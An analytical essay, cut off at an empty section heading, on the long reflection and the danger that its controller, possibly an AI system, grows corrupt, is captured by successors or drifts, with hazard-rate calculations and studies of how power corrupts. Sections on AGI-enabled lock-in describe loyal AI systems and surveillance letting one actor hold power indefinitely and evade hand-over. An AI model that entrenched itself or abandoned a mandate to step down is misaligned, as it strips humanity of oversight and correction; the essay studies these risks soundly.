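# Value drift and corruption of a controller during a long reflection

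## The long reflection and what its controller must do

The long reflection is a proposed period, lasting centuries or far longer, in which humanity would work out what is valuable before making any large-scale, irreversible choice. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill, in interviews from 2018, and Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice* (2020), gave the idea its present form. In both versions, the reflection begins once humanity has made existential risk very low. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of any other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny that never ends.

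Somebody has to guard a long reflection. A controller here means a single person, group, state or AI system with enough power to protect, distort or end the reflection. It has custody of the reflection until the hand-over, when it gives up its special power and the result of the reflection takes effect. Neither philosopher asked for a controller, but one may come about anyway, which creates two competing dangers. The controller may go bad during centuries of custody, or it may skip the reflection, settle the future according to the values of the day, and lose whatever better values later thought would have found.

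### The proposal

MacAskill starts from past moral errors. Aristotle was brilliant and took ethics seriously, yet he defended slavery. MacAskill told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people today probably make equally deep mistakes with equal confidence. If they settled other stars tomorrow, they would take those mistakes with them.

Ord makes the reflection the second of three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. It then reflects, and only afterwards begins to achieve its potential. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post on the subject, reproduces a passage in which Ord allows for several endings. People might find the moral truth, if there is one. Failing that, they might converge on whatever answer an ideal process of reflection would give. If convergence is impossible, they would look for the future that best reconciles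 the remaining views. A note to the passage discusses adherents of different worldviews making deals and dividing up the galaxies between them.

Estimates of the time needed differ by a factor of thousands. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists four: "centuries (or more)" from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from Hilary Greaves and co-authors in 2019, thousands or millions of years from the writer Wei Dai, also in 2019, and perhaps a million years from MacAskill in 2018. MacAskill has also imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. Ord calls his figure a guess, and the others look like guesses too.

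Long delays seem acceptable to these writers because the universe is large and recedes slowly. Ord estimates that each year of waiting loses about one part in five billion of humanity's potential. At that rate, waiting 10,000 years would lose two parts in a million, and waiting a million years would lose one part in 5,000, provided that nothing goes wrong in the meantime. AI might also shorten the wait. *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent essay defending the idea of a long reflection, suggests that AI-assisted thinking could at some point achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand.

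### Five tasks

A single controller in charge of the long reflection would have five tasks. It must prevent war and catastrophe for the whole period. It must block irreversible acts. The standard example is unapproved space settlement, since nobody can call back a fleet that left at close to the speed of light. It must keep debate free. Finally, it must recognise when the reflection has reached a result, and then carry out the hand-over.

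Blocking irreversible acts and keeping debate free are in tension. A controller that watches every laboratory for forbidden weapons also learns who is meeting whom to argue that custody should end. Ord points out that truth is only one of the things that make an idea spread and stick, and that it counts for more where people encourage rigorous debate. Refraining from censorship is therefore not enough, and the controller would have to maintain a culture of rigorous debate as well as a set of rights. *Reading List Preview* also raises the concern that people who enjoy reflecting will come to think that anyone who disagrees has simply not reflected enough, and will lose sympathy for them.

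Recognising a result may be the hardest of the five tasks. Each of Ord's endings needs different evidence, and near-universal agreement could mean that people have found the truth, that they share a mistake, or that they have too much to lose by dissenting. The same blogger asks how anyone could know that the process was complete. A controller would have to answer that question despite an obvious interest in saying "not yet", because it would lose its position once it declared the process complete.

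The difficulty remains if the controller passes the decision to everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, notes that if ending the long reflection requires a strong consensus, any small group can block it, and the regime could continue forever.

### How much power this takes

Felix Stocker made the most developed objection in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020). He begins with nuclear war, arguing that the technology is well understood and the danger comes from politics, so removing that danger would take a radically different political order, perhaps a global government or a single hegemon with a monopoly on nuclear power.

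Stocker also argues that some people would refuse to wait through the reflection. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations, and each would have to give up gains from new technology for the sake of people further from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids. It is rational for a group to leave if it values being first into the galaxy above a better-chosen future, much as it may have been rational for the Allies to build the atomic bomb before the Axis could. Once everybody expects somebody to leave, the rest no longer have a reason to wait. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could hold them all back.

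He ultimately objects to the order of events. People wanted the reflection to examine choices such as world government, the enhancement of human intelligence (which MacAskill thought might come first), and the very long lifespans that might make 10,000 years of patience bearable. But all of these would be in place before the reflection began.

Stocker considers whether a faster reflection could reduce the risk of defection. He cites estimates that all human thinking so far amounts to some 10^36 computations, and that a planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 a second. A reflection that took days would leave little time for anyone to defect. But people would first have to build the computer, and he thinks the years of building it would carry the same dangers as the long reflection.

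He overstates his case when he says everyone would know that the reflection had no chance of being completed. Defection unravels the process only if defectors can expect to succeed, and a strong enough enforcer can prevent that. But accepting this answer means granting most of what he wanted to show, because the reflection then becomes feasible through somebody who can stop anyone on Earth from leaving it. A better reply is that people can in principle dismantle a political order, unlike a departed starship. The problem of the hand-over is whether they still can after a thousand years.

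### What the proponents asked for

Ord warned from the start, in passages that Hanson quotes at length, that a world with one point of control could raise existential risk by leading to global totalitarianism or making bad values permanent. He guessed that a "bare minimum" of binding international constraints would do better, just enough to keep actors in one or two countries from endangering everybody.

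Hanson thinks a minimum would not be enough. He argues that many small, correlated choices add up within a few decades to changes that people could reverse only with enormous effort. Preventing such changes for centuries would take coordination far more intrusive than anything needed against nuclear war, asteroids or pandemics, and he thinks it would deserve to be called world government.

Ord answered this in the comments under *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Wei Dai, July 2026). Dai had proposed a rival name for the long reflection and taken a more pessimistic view, arguing that humans are too flawed to build or oversee powerful AI safely and that time to think will not by itself fix those flaws. Ord agreed with much of this and explained what he had meant, though he and Dai differ over how far traps along the way could derail the process.

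He had envisaged the reflection happening before superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), with help from safer, narrower tools such as theorem provers. He wants no formal structure for it, because philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have improved morality over some three thousand years without one, and formalising the process might increase the chance of getting stuck. He would restrain only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence and a human diaspora through the galaxy. People would delay these until they were sure that the risk was low or unavoidable, or had worked out a safer version. They could then adopt the worthwhile ones without waiting for the reflection to finish. He says that Hanson attacks a straw man, a ban on all new technology. Ideally, he would have the reflection last thousands of years, and he treats millions as the upper bound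 before the losses from delay become appreciable.

This answers much of Hanson's complaint, since ordinary social change would continue. It is a weaker answer to Stocker. The thinking may need no formal structure, but a delay of thousands of years on superintelligence binds everyone, including whoever would gain most by breaking it. Somebody has to detect and stop any attempt to break it, which could require a very strong enforcer even if there are very few rules.

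### Why custody by one actor still matters

AI may also concentrate power before any reflection has begun. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman examine what artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make possible, by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials, who could mount a coup or stand aside while others did. A regime that used loyal AI systems for its essential work would no longer have that weakness. If it also had uncontested military and economic dominance, it could build loyal systems that far outnumbered its possible opponents, and watch everyone else at little cost.

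The three authors think the surveillance might only need to prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction, building an institution of comparable strength, or leaving to colonise space. The guardian of a long reflection also has to prevent the first and third, and probably the second. A guardian therefore needs more or less the same equipment as a permanent ruler, and an outsider could not tell from the equipment which of the two its owner intended to be.

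They argue that such an institution is feasible, not that it is likely. They take AGI as given and suspect that, with enough time and effort, developers could learn to give AI systems the goals they intend, though they leave open whether this will happen. They also think it more likely than not that an institution could then practically eliminate any internal drift in its values that it wanted to prevent. They describe how such an institution could arise gradually, without a grand plan. AGI could make wars and shifts of power come so fast that people in charge would want far more stability just to live out their own lives. Once they had secured a few decades of stability, they could extend it to a few centuries and think about their values in the meantime. If all of humanity took part in the decisions, this might look like Ord's long reflection, but the same process could happen with a small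 group in charge.

In that world, Ord's preferred sequence of reflection first and superintelligence later is no longer possible. The idea of viatopia, a newer and broader concept of a society on course for a good future, is based on the assumption that superintelligence already exists. The remaining question is whether the group in charge will let a reflection run, protect it, and then step down.

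### Lock-in, and three ways for custody to fail

Everyone in this debate fears lock-in, or at least wants to postpone it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it by what an extremely well-informed observer could predict. This observer has watched millions of similar civilisations but still cannot foresee effectively random things such as the weather. An important feature of the long-run future locks in at a given time if the observer would be notably uncertain about it before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities keeping a non-trivial probability.

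Ord instead defines lock-in as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". *AGI and Lock-in* objects that this definition requires specifying who would be doing the changing. For example, a controller might be able to resign at any time, though no informed observer expects it ever to do so. On Ord's test it is unclear whether anything has locked in, since one person can still change everything. On the test of prediction, the controller's rule has already locked in. Prediction is therefore the more useful test for custody, where the danger lies in what the controller will do rather than what it could do. However, as *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges, this test does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of people who have thought for a very long time and would still listen to a new argument. Lock-in is therefore not always a disaster,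 and a reflection that went well could end in lock-in.

Custody can fail in three ways. To distinguish them, suppose a nine-member council has custody and AI inspectors enforce its ban on unapproved launches.

A controller becomes corrupt when it starts to use its custody for its own interests. In the fortieth year, the nine begin to approve launches for themselves. They reserve the best sites on Mars for their families and put off the review that would expose this.

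Successor capture means that the position passes to people or systems that do not share its original purpose. This time the nine stay honest until they die, but each vacancy goes to a candidate whom the chief of the inspectorate recommends. After a century, every seat belongs to someone who does not take the hand-over seriously. None of these people has betrayed the original purpose, because none of them ever held it.

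Ideological drift is a change in the shared doctrine of the controller and its society that better reasons or better information did not cause. It can happen without bad intent. Suppose that after three hundred years of waiting, people have come to feel that waiting is what decent people do. Schools praise it, and candidates for the council compete to show how much of it they can bear. When philosophers present a strong case for settling a nearby star, the public finds the idea indecent and the council sincerely agrees. Hanson expects something similar, with people so used to a static world of discussion about values that many come to see it as ideal. If the council had instead refused because new evidence showed that settlement would lead to war, the change would count as moral learning, and custody would be working as intended. Someone who saw only the refusal could not tell whether it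 came from drift or learning.

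## How yearly risks add up over centuries

Corruption, successor capture and ideological drift could each be unlikely in any one year and still be almost certain within a millennium. Their likelihood depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that custody fails in a given year if it has not failed already.

### Survival at a constant rate

Suppose that the hazard rate is a constant, h, and let S(T) be the probability that custody survives for T years. In a very short time dt, a custody that has survived so far fails with probability h × dt, so S shrinks by h × S × dt. In other words, dS/dT = −hS. Since S(0) = 1, the solution is:

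S(T) = exp(−hT)

The mean time to failure is 1/h years, or 200 years if the rate is 0.5%.

| Hazard rate per year | 100 years | 500 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 0.005% | practically nil |
| 0.5% | 61% | 8% | 0.7% | practically nil |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 90% |

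Someone who watched a controller with a 0.5% yearly risk of failure for twenty years would have a 90% chance of seeing nothing go wrong, but the controller would have less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years. For a 90% chance of lasting that long, the yearly risk has to be about 0.01%. This corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 9,500 years, nearly twice as long as states have existed. The 10,000 years of debate that MacAskill has imagined would require a yearly risk ten times lower still for the same 90% chance.

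Rates for separate dangers add up. If corruption and successor capture each have a rate of 0.2% and ideological drift has a rate of 0.1%, the total is 0.5%. Eliminating corruption altogether would then raise the chance of surviving 1,000 years from 0.7% to only 5%. (If the danger comes mainly at successions, one should count successions rather than years, but the compounding works the same way.)

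A shorter custody also helps. If AI-assisted thinking cut the reflection to ten years, custody would have a 95% chance of surviving it at a yearly risk of 0.5%. This works for dangers that grow with calendar time, such as an attack from outside, but it may not work for drift. A society that thinks a hundred times faster might also drift a hundred times faster, in which case the risk of drift would depend on the amount of thinking rather than the number of years.

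The same arithmetic appears in the debate about extinction. Ord puts the risk of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six, equivalent to about 0.18% a year. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, point out that this risk would reach 84% over 1,000 years if it stayed constant. They expect it to fall, because they think a world system of governance is likely to emerge and would reduce war, arms races and failures of cooperation. A controller that removed this risk completely, but whose custody had a 0.5% chance of failing each year, would replace it with a more frequent hazard. That hazard might still be less bad, since people can live through a failed custody and may sometimes recover from it.

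### What history suggests about the rate

Nobody has controlled a long reflection, so the closest evidence comes from nations, empires and constitutions. In the undated paper *Everything is transitory, for sufficiently large values of "transitory"*, Anders Sandberg, a researcher on long-term futures, estimated that a nation has about a 0.5% chance of ceasing to exist each year.

Studies of empires give similar figures. Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that the lifespans of 41 ancient empires follow an exponential distribution, which is what a constant hazard rate produces. The mean lifespan was 220 years, which implies a hazard rate of about 0.45% a year. At that rate, about four of the 41 empires would be expected to last at least 500 years, and four did, according to the data reprinted in Discover Magazine's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*.

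Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. Their mean lifespan was 298 years, which gives a rate of about 0.34% a year. The median was 210 years, close to the 207 that an exponential distribution predicts. The lifespans did not differ significantly from that distribution (p = 0.71), though the test is lenient because he took the mean from the same data. At this rate an empire has a 3.5% chance of reaching 1,000 years, and at least five of the 168 did.

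These figures depend on what counts as the same empire. Rome lasts 400 years in Arbesman's data and just over 1,000 in Ciliberti's. Elam, in what is now Iran, lasts 1,000 years in Arbesman's data and about 2,000 in Ciliberti's. Ciliberti's database also counts Rome as one empire but each Chinese dynasty separately. He argues that such choices don't much affect his results, and the two studies agree to within a factor of 1.5.

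Written rules have been much less durable. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) puts the life expectancy of a national constitution since 1789 at about 19 years. If 19 is the mean, the yearly risk of a constitution ending is 5%, and if it is the median, the risk is 3.6%. At either rate, a constitution has practically no chance of lasting 1,000 years. Individual rulers also hold power only briefly. *Exponential reign lengths revealed and explained* (Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg) reports a half-life of ten years for the reigns of Chinese emperors.

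The yearly risk may not be constant. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues applied survival analysis to hundreds of premodern states. This method is used to study deaths in organisms and breakdowns in machines. The risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. The researchers suggest causes including environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and extractive institutions. A Washington State University report compares this pattern with human ageing. A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, so few people live past 100. Because the risk for states levels off, a few last far longer than usual.

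If custody ages in this way, surviving the first century is weak evidence that it will survive later ones. If the yearly risk of failure climbed steadily from zero to 0.5% over 200 years and then stayed there, custody would have an 88% chance of surviving its first century, compared with 61% at a constant 0.5%. Its chance of surviving 1,000 years would be only slightly better, at 1.1% instead of 0.7%. Failure rates can also follow other patterns. *Cliophysics*, a study of political stability in Africa, found that in some countries they were high at first, then low, then high again. A constant rate is reasonable for estimating orders of magnitude but predicts poorly what will happen in a particular century.

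### Whether the historical rates carry over

A controller with advanced AI might not face the dangers that ended past empires. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, lists reasons why emperors and dictators could not keep things as they were: they died and handed power to others, new generations replaced the old, governments could not monitor most of what went on, and natural events upset their plans. He thinks technology could greatly weaken all of these causes. It seems less likely to end competition between societies, though one society might get so far ahead that it has no rivals left.

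Removing rivals might help less than one would expect. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a simulation of agrarian states in which growing neighbours annexed 70% of all states and internal crises ended the other 30%. The largest empires in the simulation, which few rivals could invade, all collapsed from within, and they did not last as long as their safety from invasion would suggest. If removing rivals eliminated 70% of the risk, a yearly risk of 0.5% would fall to 0.15%, and the chance of lasting 1,000 years would be 22%. The lifespans of the largest empires suggest that this estimate may be too high.

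They collapsed because population growth used up the opportunities available to elites. An administration run by AI systems might not have this problem. The result still shows a problem with subtracting causes of state death one at a time, because a state that avoids conquest lasts long enough to face dangers it would otherwise not have reached.

There is thus no firm reason to treat 0.5% as a ceiling or a floor. Technology could push the rate well below it. But these studies all count the end of a state or its rules, and custody can fail long before that, so the rate of custody failure could be higher.

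### Survival of the institution and survival of its purpose

A controller can abandon its purpose while keeping its name, offices and army. The Roman state began its harshest persecution of Christians in 303 and made Christianity its official religion in 380, but a table of empires shows no change between those dates.

An institution's purpose is at most as likely to survive as the institution itself, and may be much less likely. Suppose institutions end at a rate of 0.5% a year, and those still standing lose their purpose at the same rate. The chance that an institution lasts 1,000 years is then about 0.7%, but the chance that it lasts with its purpose intact is about 0.005%, because the combined rate is 1% a year. An estimate based only on historical lifespans would be about 150 times too high.

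Philip Trammell, an economist who studies long-term philanthropy, tried to estimate the combined rate of both kinds of failure. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had taken a cursory look at foundations and other institutions from roughly the past thousand years. For those that explicitly aimed to last a long time and had fairly well-defined values, his estimate was about 0.5% a year, which he called very tentative. The true rate could well be higher, because a cursory look is probably more likely to miss a slow change in a foundation's aims than the seizure of its money.

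Institutions may even survive because they change. According to a comment in the University of Exeter's report on the study of aging states, some past societies came through crises and lasted much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process". Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton likewise argue that flexible constitutions last longer. A controller that imitated these survivors would be more likely to exist in the year 3000, but might be less likely to still want to carry out the hand-over.

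Famous survivors such as the Republic of Venice, which lasted just over a thousand years, mislead because they may have survived by luck. If 1,000 institutions each had a 0.5% chance of failing each year, about seven would be left after 1,000 years, each with the same 0.5% chance of failing the next year. A historian who studied only those seven might find wise founders and clever rules in every one, although by assumption they were no safer than the 993 that failed. To learn whether the founders and rules made any difference, the historian would have to find out how many of the 993 had them too.

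If institutions differ in sturdiness, long survival is some evidence that an institution is sturdy. *Does America's survival mean that it's a resilient country?* (2014), a post on the blog Noahpinion, answers "Maybe", because it depends on what causes countries to topple. A wall still standing after a bombardment was at least not weak, but an airplane may be less reliable after thirty years in service than on the day it left the factory.

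Both effects could operate among states. Arbesman and Ciliberti found that the hazard rate stays roughly flat as states age, and Scheffer and colleagues found that it rises before levelling off. If some states were much sturdier than others and none aged, the rate would instead decline, because the weak ones would fall early. The findings are therefore some evidence against a hidden class of very durable states, though ageing could be masking its effect on the rate.

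### When nobody knows the rate

Nobody knows the hazard rate for an AI-backed controller, so the probability that custody lasts is the average of its chances under each plausible rate, weighted by how likely each rate is. Suppose the rate is either 1% or 0.01% a year, with even odds. Custody has almost no chance of lasting 1,000 years at 1% and a 90% chance at 0.01%, so the overall probability is 45%. Averaging the rates first gives 0.505% a year, which leads to an incorrect probability of 0.6%.

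The gap arises because exp(−hT) is convex in h. A rate below the average raises the chance of successful custody by more than a rate equally far above the average lowers it. The gap grows with time because custodies with a high rate tend to fail early. An observer who started with even odds should consider the low rate 73% likely after a century of successful custody and more than 99% likely after five centuries. The observer's estimate of the yearly risk would fall from 0.505% to 0.28% and then to 0.017%, even though the true rate had not changed.

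Economists met the same mathematics in discounting, where they convert future costs into present ones. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) describes the declining discount rate that the economist Martin Weitzman proposed. It begins at the average of the candidate rates, and the speed of its decline depends on how widely they are spread. Applied to a hazard rate with mean m and standard deviation s, and assuming a gamma distribution (a common bell-like or skewed curve for positive quantities), his approach gives:

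S(T) = (1 + T × s²/m)^(−m²/s²)

If m and s are both 0.5%, custody has a 17% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If the yearly rate were known to be 0.5%, the chance would be 0.7%.

Averaging over the uncertainty is standard practice when data are scarce. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, a 2026 paper on nuclear risk with only eight qualifying incidents, reports results both for central parameter values and averaged over the uncertain parameters.

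The 45% figure is less reassuring than it looks because nearly all of it comes from the even odds given to a rate of 0.01%. The result is roughly nine-tenths of the probability assigned to that rate being achievable, so someone who assigned it 10% would end up with 9%. None of the historical studies found a rate anywhere near 0.01%, so confidence in it has to come from arguments about what technology could change. Uncertainty about the rate also doesn't make a given controller safer, though it is a reason to find out which kind of controller one has, preferably before custody begins.

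### Lock-in escape velocity

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill gives a reason to expect very low rates. He imagines a world government whose leaders can make it very likely that they stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to develop the means of staying in power for another 20, and use those 20 to secure another 40. Through this process, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity", a brief hold on power could become indefinite.

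After n periods, the government has been in power for 10 × (2^n − 1) years, so seven periods cover 1,270 years. If each period has a 5% chance of failure, the government survives all seven with probability 0.95^7, or 70%. At a constant 0.5% a year, its chance of lasting that long would be 0.2%. The first figure is higher because a 5% chance of failure is about 0.5% a year in the first decade, close to the historical figure for nations, but only 0.008% a year in the seventh period, which lasts 640 years.

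The main question is whether the rate could fall so fast. MacAskill accepts that civilisation has been in constant flux, but compares it to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot. He thinks the main sources of flux may soon end. Rulers may no longer have to die or leave their plans to successors whose values they cannot choose. A global hegemon would have no outside rivals, and a society that had discovered nearly everything would face no more upheavals from new technology. He also thinks leaders would want to stay in power, since it helps them protect whatever they value.

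These are reasons for the rate to fall, but they do not show that each period can be twice as long as the last at the same risk. At the start of the seventh period, the government has been in power for 630 years and must have a 95% chance of getting through the next 640 without failing, a span longer than its whole history. The overall chance of success depends heavily on the risk per period. A 20% chance of failure in each period would leave a 21% chance of getting through all 1,270 years, and a 50% chance of failure would leave less than 1%.

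For survival without limit, the failure chances must have a finite sum. More exactly, if p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on are the chances of failure in successive periods, all below 100%, then the probability of never failing is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…, and this product is above zero only if p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. It is not enough for the failure chances to shrink, because they can shrink too slowly:

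| Chance of failure in successive periods | Sum | Survival for 1,270 years | Survival for 1.3 million years | Survival forever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5%, 5%, 5%, … | infinite | 70% | 42% | 0% |
| 5%, 2.5%, 1.67%, … (5% divided by the period's number) | infinite | 88% | 84% | 0% |
| 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … (halving each time) | 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A ruler who wants to stay in power forever needs the yearly risks to have a finite sum. This matters much less for a controller that intends to step down, since risks with an infinite sum can still leave good odds over a million years.

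Surveillance, loyal AI systems and the absence of rivals protect a controller's position whether or not it still intends to give that position up. Suppose a controller has a 70% chance of holding power for 1,270 years, and an independent chance of only 0.1% each year of losing its purpose. Its purpose has a 28% chance of lasting that long, so the controller has about a 20% chance of keeping both.

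The danger is also mostly one-way. Karnofsky observes that a society that keeps its future open has ever more chances to become one that wants to lock things in, whereas a few years under the second kind of society could settle matters indefinitely. Historically, the hazards that brought down good governments also brought down bad ones. But if a controller with a secure hold on those 1,270 years became corrupt in year 300, it would have 970 years left, and nobody could remove it.

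## How holding power can corrupt the controller

A controller that is corrupt by year 300 may have been a bad choice from the start, because ruthless people may be more likely to seek and win great power. But it may also have begun with good intentions. Holding power can change people and cut them off from honest information, and it gives a controller a growing interest in keeping custody. Better screening might keep out ruthless candidates, but the other dangers could affect someone who would have passed any test on the first day.

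Almost all the evidence concerns humans, so it applies directly to a controller that is a person or a small group, and only by analogy to an AI system.

### Who seeks and wins such power

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill claims that people likely to become global dictators are more likely than others to have traits from what psychologists call the "dark tetrad": Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy (callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt) and sadism. He thinks such a dictator would be more likely than an average person to do extremely bad things, such as torturing enemies for entertainment.

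*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, a 2020 essay by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, explains how this selection might work. Machiavellian and narcissistic people often crave power, so more of them compete for it, and their readiness to deceive can help them win. They may also be better at keeping it, because they will remove rivals whom a more scrupulous leader would leave alone. Stalin, for example, repeatedly turned against former comrades.

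The evidence about real dictators is thin. MacAskill's bibliography lists Scientific American's *The Psychology of Dictatorship*, a blog post on Kim Jong-il that draws on work by the psychologists Coolidge and Segal. Their 2009 paper, *Is Kim Jong-il like Saddam Hussein and Adolf Hitler?*, compared a South Korean psychiatrist's answers to a 225-item questionnaire about Kim's personality with earlier ratings of Hussein, by 11 Iraqis who had known him for a median of 24 years, and of Hitler, by five academic experts. The same six personality disorders scored highest for all three men: sadistic, paranoid, antisocial, narcissistic, schizoid and schizotypal. Across all 14 disorders on the questionnaire, Kim's ranking correlated at 0.76 with both Hussein's and Hitler's.

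Coolidge and Segal advise caution, since they had only one informant for Kim and did not know how biased that person was. A bigger problem for MacAskill's claim is that the informants rated all three men after they had held power for years, so the ratings can't separate traits that helped them win power from traits that power produced. Kim also succeeded his father, which makes him a poor example of a ruthless outsider winning an open contest. Without ratings of milder dictators, nobody can tell whether the profile fits dictators in general or only infamous ones.

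*The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) uses ratings by more than 1,800 scholars to compare 14 elected leaders with autocratic tendencies, including Putin, Erdoğan, Orbán and Trump, with 143 other candidates in recent elections. On a scale from 0 to 4, the 14 averaged 3.05 for psychopathy and the others 2.15. The 14 also scored higher on narcissism and Machiavellianism. Some of the gap is associated with ideology, since right-wing candidates outside the group averaged 2.55 for psychopathy. About six scholars rated each candidate, answering two questions per trait, and on average they leaned slightly to the left. They also knew how these leaders had behaved. A scholar who calls Duterte callous may simply be thinking of the killings in his war on drugs, in which case the rating can't help explain those killings.

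Studies of ordinary leaders find much smaller effects. Landay, Harms and Crede (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, combined 92 samples and found a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. They concluded that concern about psychopathic leaders in organisations may be overblown. *Narcissism and Leadership*, another meta-analysis, found that narcissists are more likely to become leaders, which their extraversion can explain, but are no better at leading. In politics, Nai (2019) found that candidates whom experts rated high in psychopathy tended to win more votes. But a Danish study that Nai and Toros cite found that politicians scored higher than voters on honesty and humility, though politicians have an obvious reason to describe themselves that way.

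Even a weak tendency for promotion to favour a trait could matter at the very top. If the trait follows a bell curve, about one person in 740 is at least three standard deviations above the average. If promotion favours the trait enough to raise the average among those promoted by 0.2 standard deviations, about one in 390 of them will be that far above the original average. Five successive promotions with the same effect would raise the figure to one in 44. Nobody has shown that the effect accumulates this way, and it might not, because the later stages of a career may reward other qualities.

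Institutions also shape what rulers do. James Vreeland found that torture is more common in dictatorships with several parties than in those with one party or none, a difference that is hard to explain by the cruelty of individual dictators. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that the evidence connecting malevolent leaders to wider risks is fairly weak. They also list rulers who came to power in autocratic systems and governed relatively well, including Marcus Aurelius, Juan Carlos I of Spain and Mikhail Gorbachev. The last two are especially relevant to custody because they gave up some of the power they had received.

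MacAskill is probably right about the direction of the effect, but nobody knows its size, which may depend on how the controller gets its position. A race to build decisive AI first might favour people who take risks and ignore warnings, whereas a committee choosing a guardian for the long reflection could look for patience. However, the committee would have trouble spotting the most dangerous candidates, who have strong reason to appear selfless. The essay *What is malevolence?* points out that dark traits are compatible with moral convictions, so a candidate could sincerely believe in the long reflection and still be a terrible choice to lead it.

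### What power does to the person who holds it

Suppose screening works and all nine council members start out decent. The classic experiment on what might happen next is *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), by the psychologist David Kipnis. He asked 28 business students to supervise workers in a simulated workplace. Half the students could change the workers' pay, transfer them or dismiss them, while the others could only use persuasion. Kipnis had fixed the workers' output in advance, so both groups saw the same performance.

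The students with more power used it and tried to influence the workers more often. They also took credit for the workers' output, rated the work lower, and were less keen to meet the workers socially. These reactions are consistent, because a supervisor who thinks people work only because he makes them has little reason to respect them for it. A controller that had kept the peace for a century might likewise credit every peaceful year to its inspectors and conclude that the public can't be trusted without them. But the study had only 28 students, and modern replications are hard to find.

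Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues reported larger experiments with real money in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). Leaders decided how much they and their followers would earn. They could benefit the group or choose options that reduced the group's total but increased their own share. The researchers varied the number of followers and the range of leaders' choices. In the first study, with 478 participants, having more followers and having more choices each made leaders more corrupt.

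The second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over repeated decisions. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both high power and high testosterone. People who scored higher on honesty made less corrupt decisions at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. If this holds more generally, choosing an honest controller would reduce corruption at the start but would not stop power from increasing it later. Mead and co-authors (2018) looked for a step between power and corruption, and found that power increased the exploitative and entitled side of narcissism in people with high testosterone.

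Researchers have also suggested that powerful people stop seeing things from other people's point of view. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some participants to recall having power over someone, and others to recall someone having power over them. Everyone then drew a capital E on their forehead. About 33% of the first group drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to an onlooker, compared with 12% of the second.

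*Many Labs 3* (2016), a project in which many universities repeated well-known experiments, tried the E task with more than 2,000 people and failed to reproduce this result. That is a good reason to disregard the original finding, but we can learn little from it about real power, because writing about a memory for a few minutes is a very weak substitute for ruling.

In *Interpersonal Power*, a review of the research, Sturm and Antonakis (2014) note that power usually creates a sense of entitlement but does not always have bad consequences. They cite *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), in which DeCelles and colleagues measured students' moral identity, meaning how central being moral was to their self-image. The students wrote about either having power or an ordinary day, then each took up to ten points from a shared pool. Taking more improved a student's chance of winning $100 but could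 empty the pool for everyone. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5.

On this evidence, power could make a good controller better. The finding conflicts with Bendahan and colleagues' result on honesty, although honesty and moral identity are different traits. Bendahan and colleagues' experiment is more informative about custody, because the leaders in its money games had actual power over other people's earnings and used it repeatedly, whereas DeCelles and colleagues used a writing exercise much like Galinsky's.

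For a controller guarding an inquiry into morality, a change in its moral reasoning might be worse than a desire for privileges. *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019) reports experiments in which having power over others made people behave more self-interestedly, even outside the setting where they held it. It also reports suggestive evidence that this happened because power weakened principled moral reasoning. *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, a collection of extracts, includes a laboratory study by Rustichini and Villeval (2012), who found that people adjust their moral principles to their actions as much as they adjust their actions to their principles. A council that had reserved the best sites on Mars for its members' families might therefore come to believe sincerely that guardians deserve them, and asking its members whether they had become corrupt would then not reveal the problem.

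Power may also change how a ruler sees other people's behaviour. Foulk's *Being the boss* describes an experiment in which employees reported treating co-workers more abusively, and felt that others were ruder to them, on days when the researchers had made them feel powerful. Imagining insults could do more harm in a controller than in an office manager, because a controller might mistake them for the beginning of a revolt.

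### What happens with more time in office

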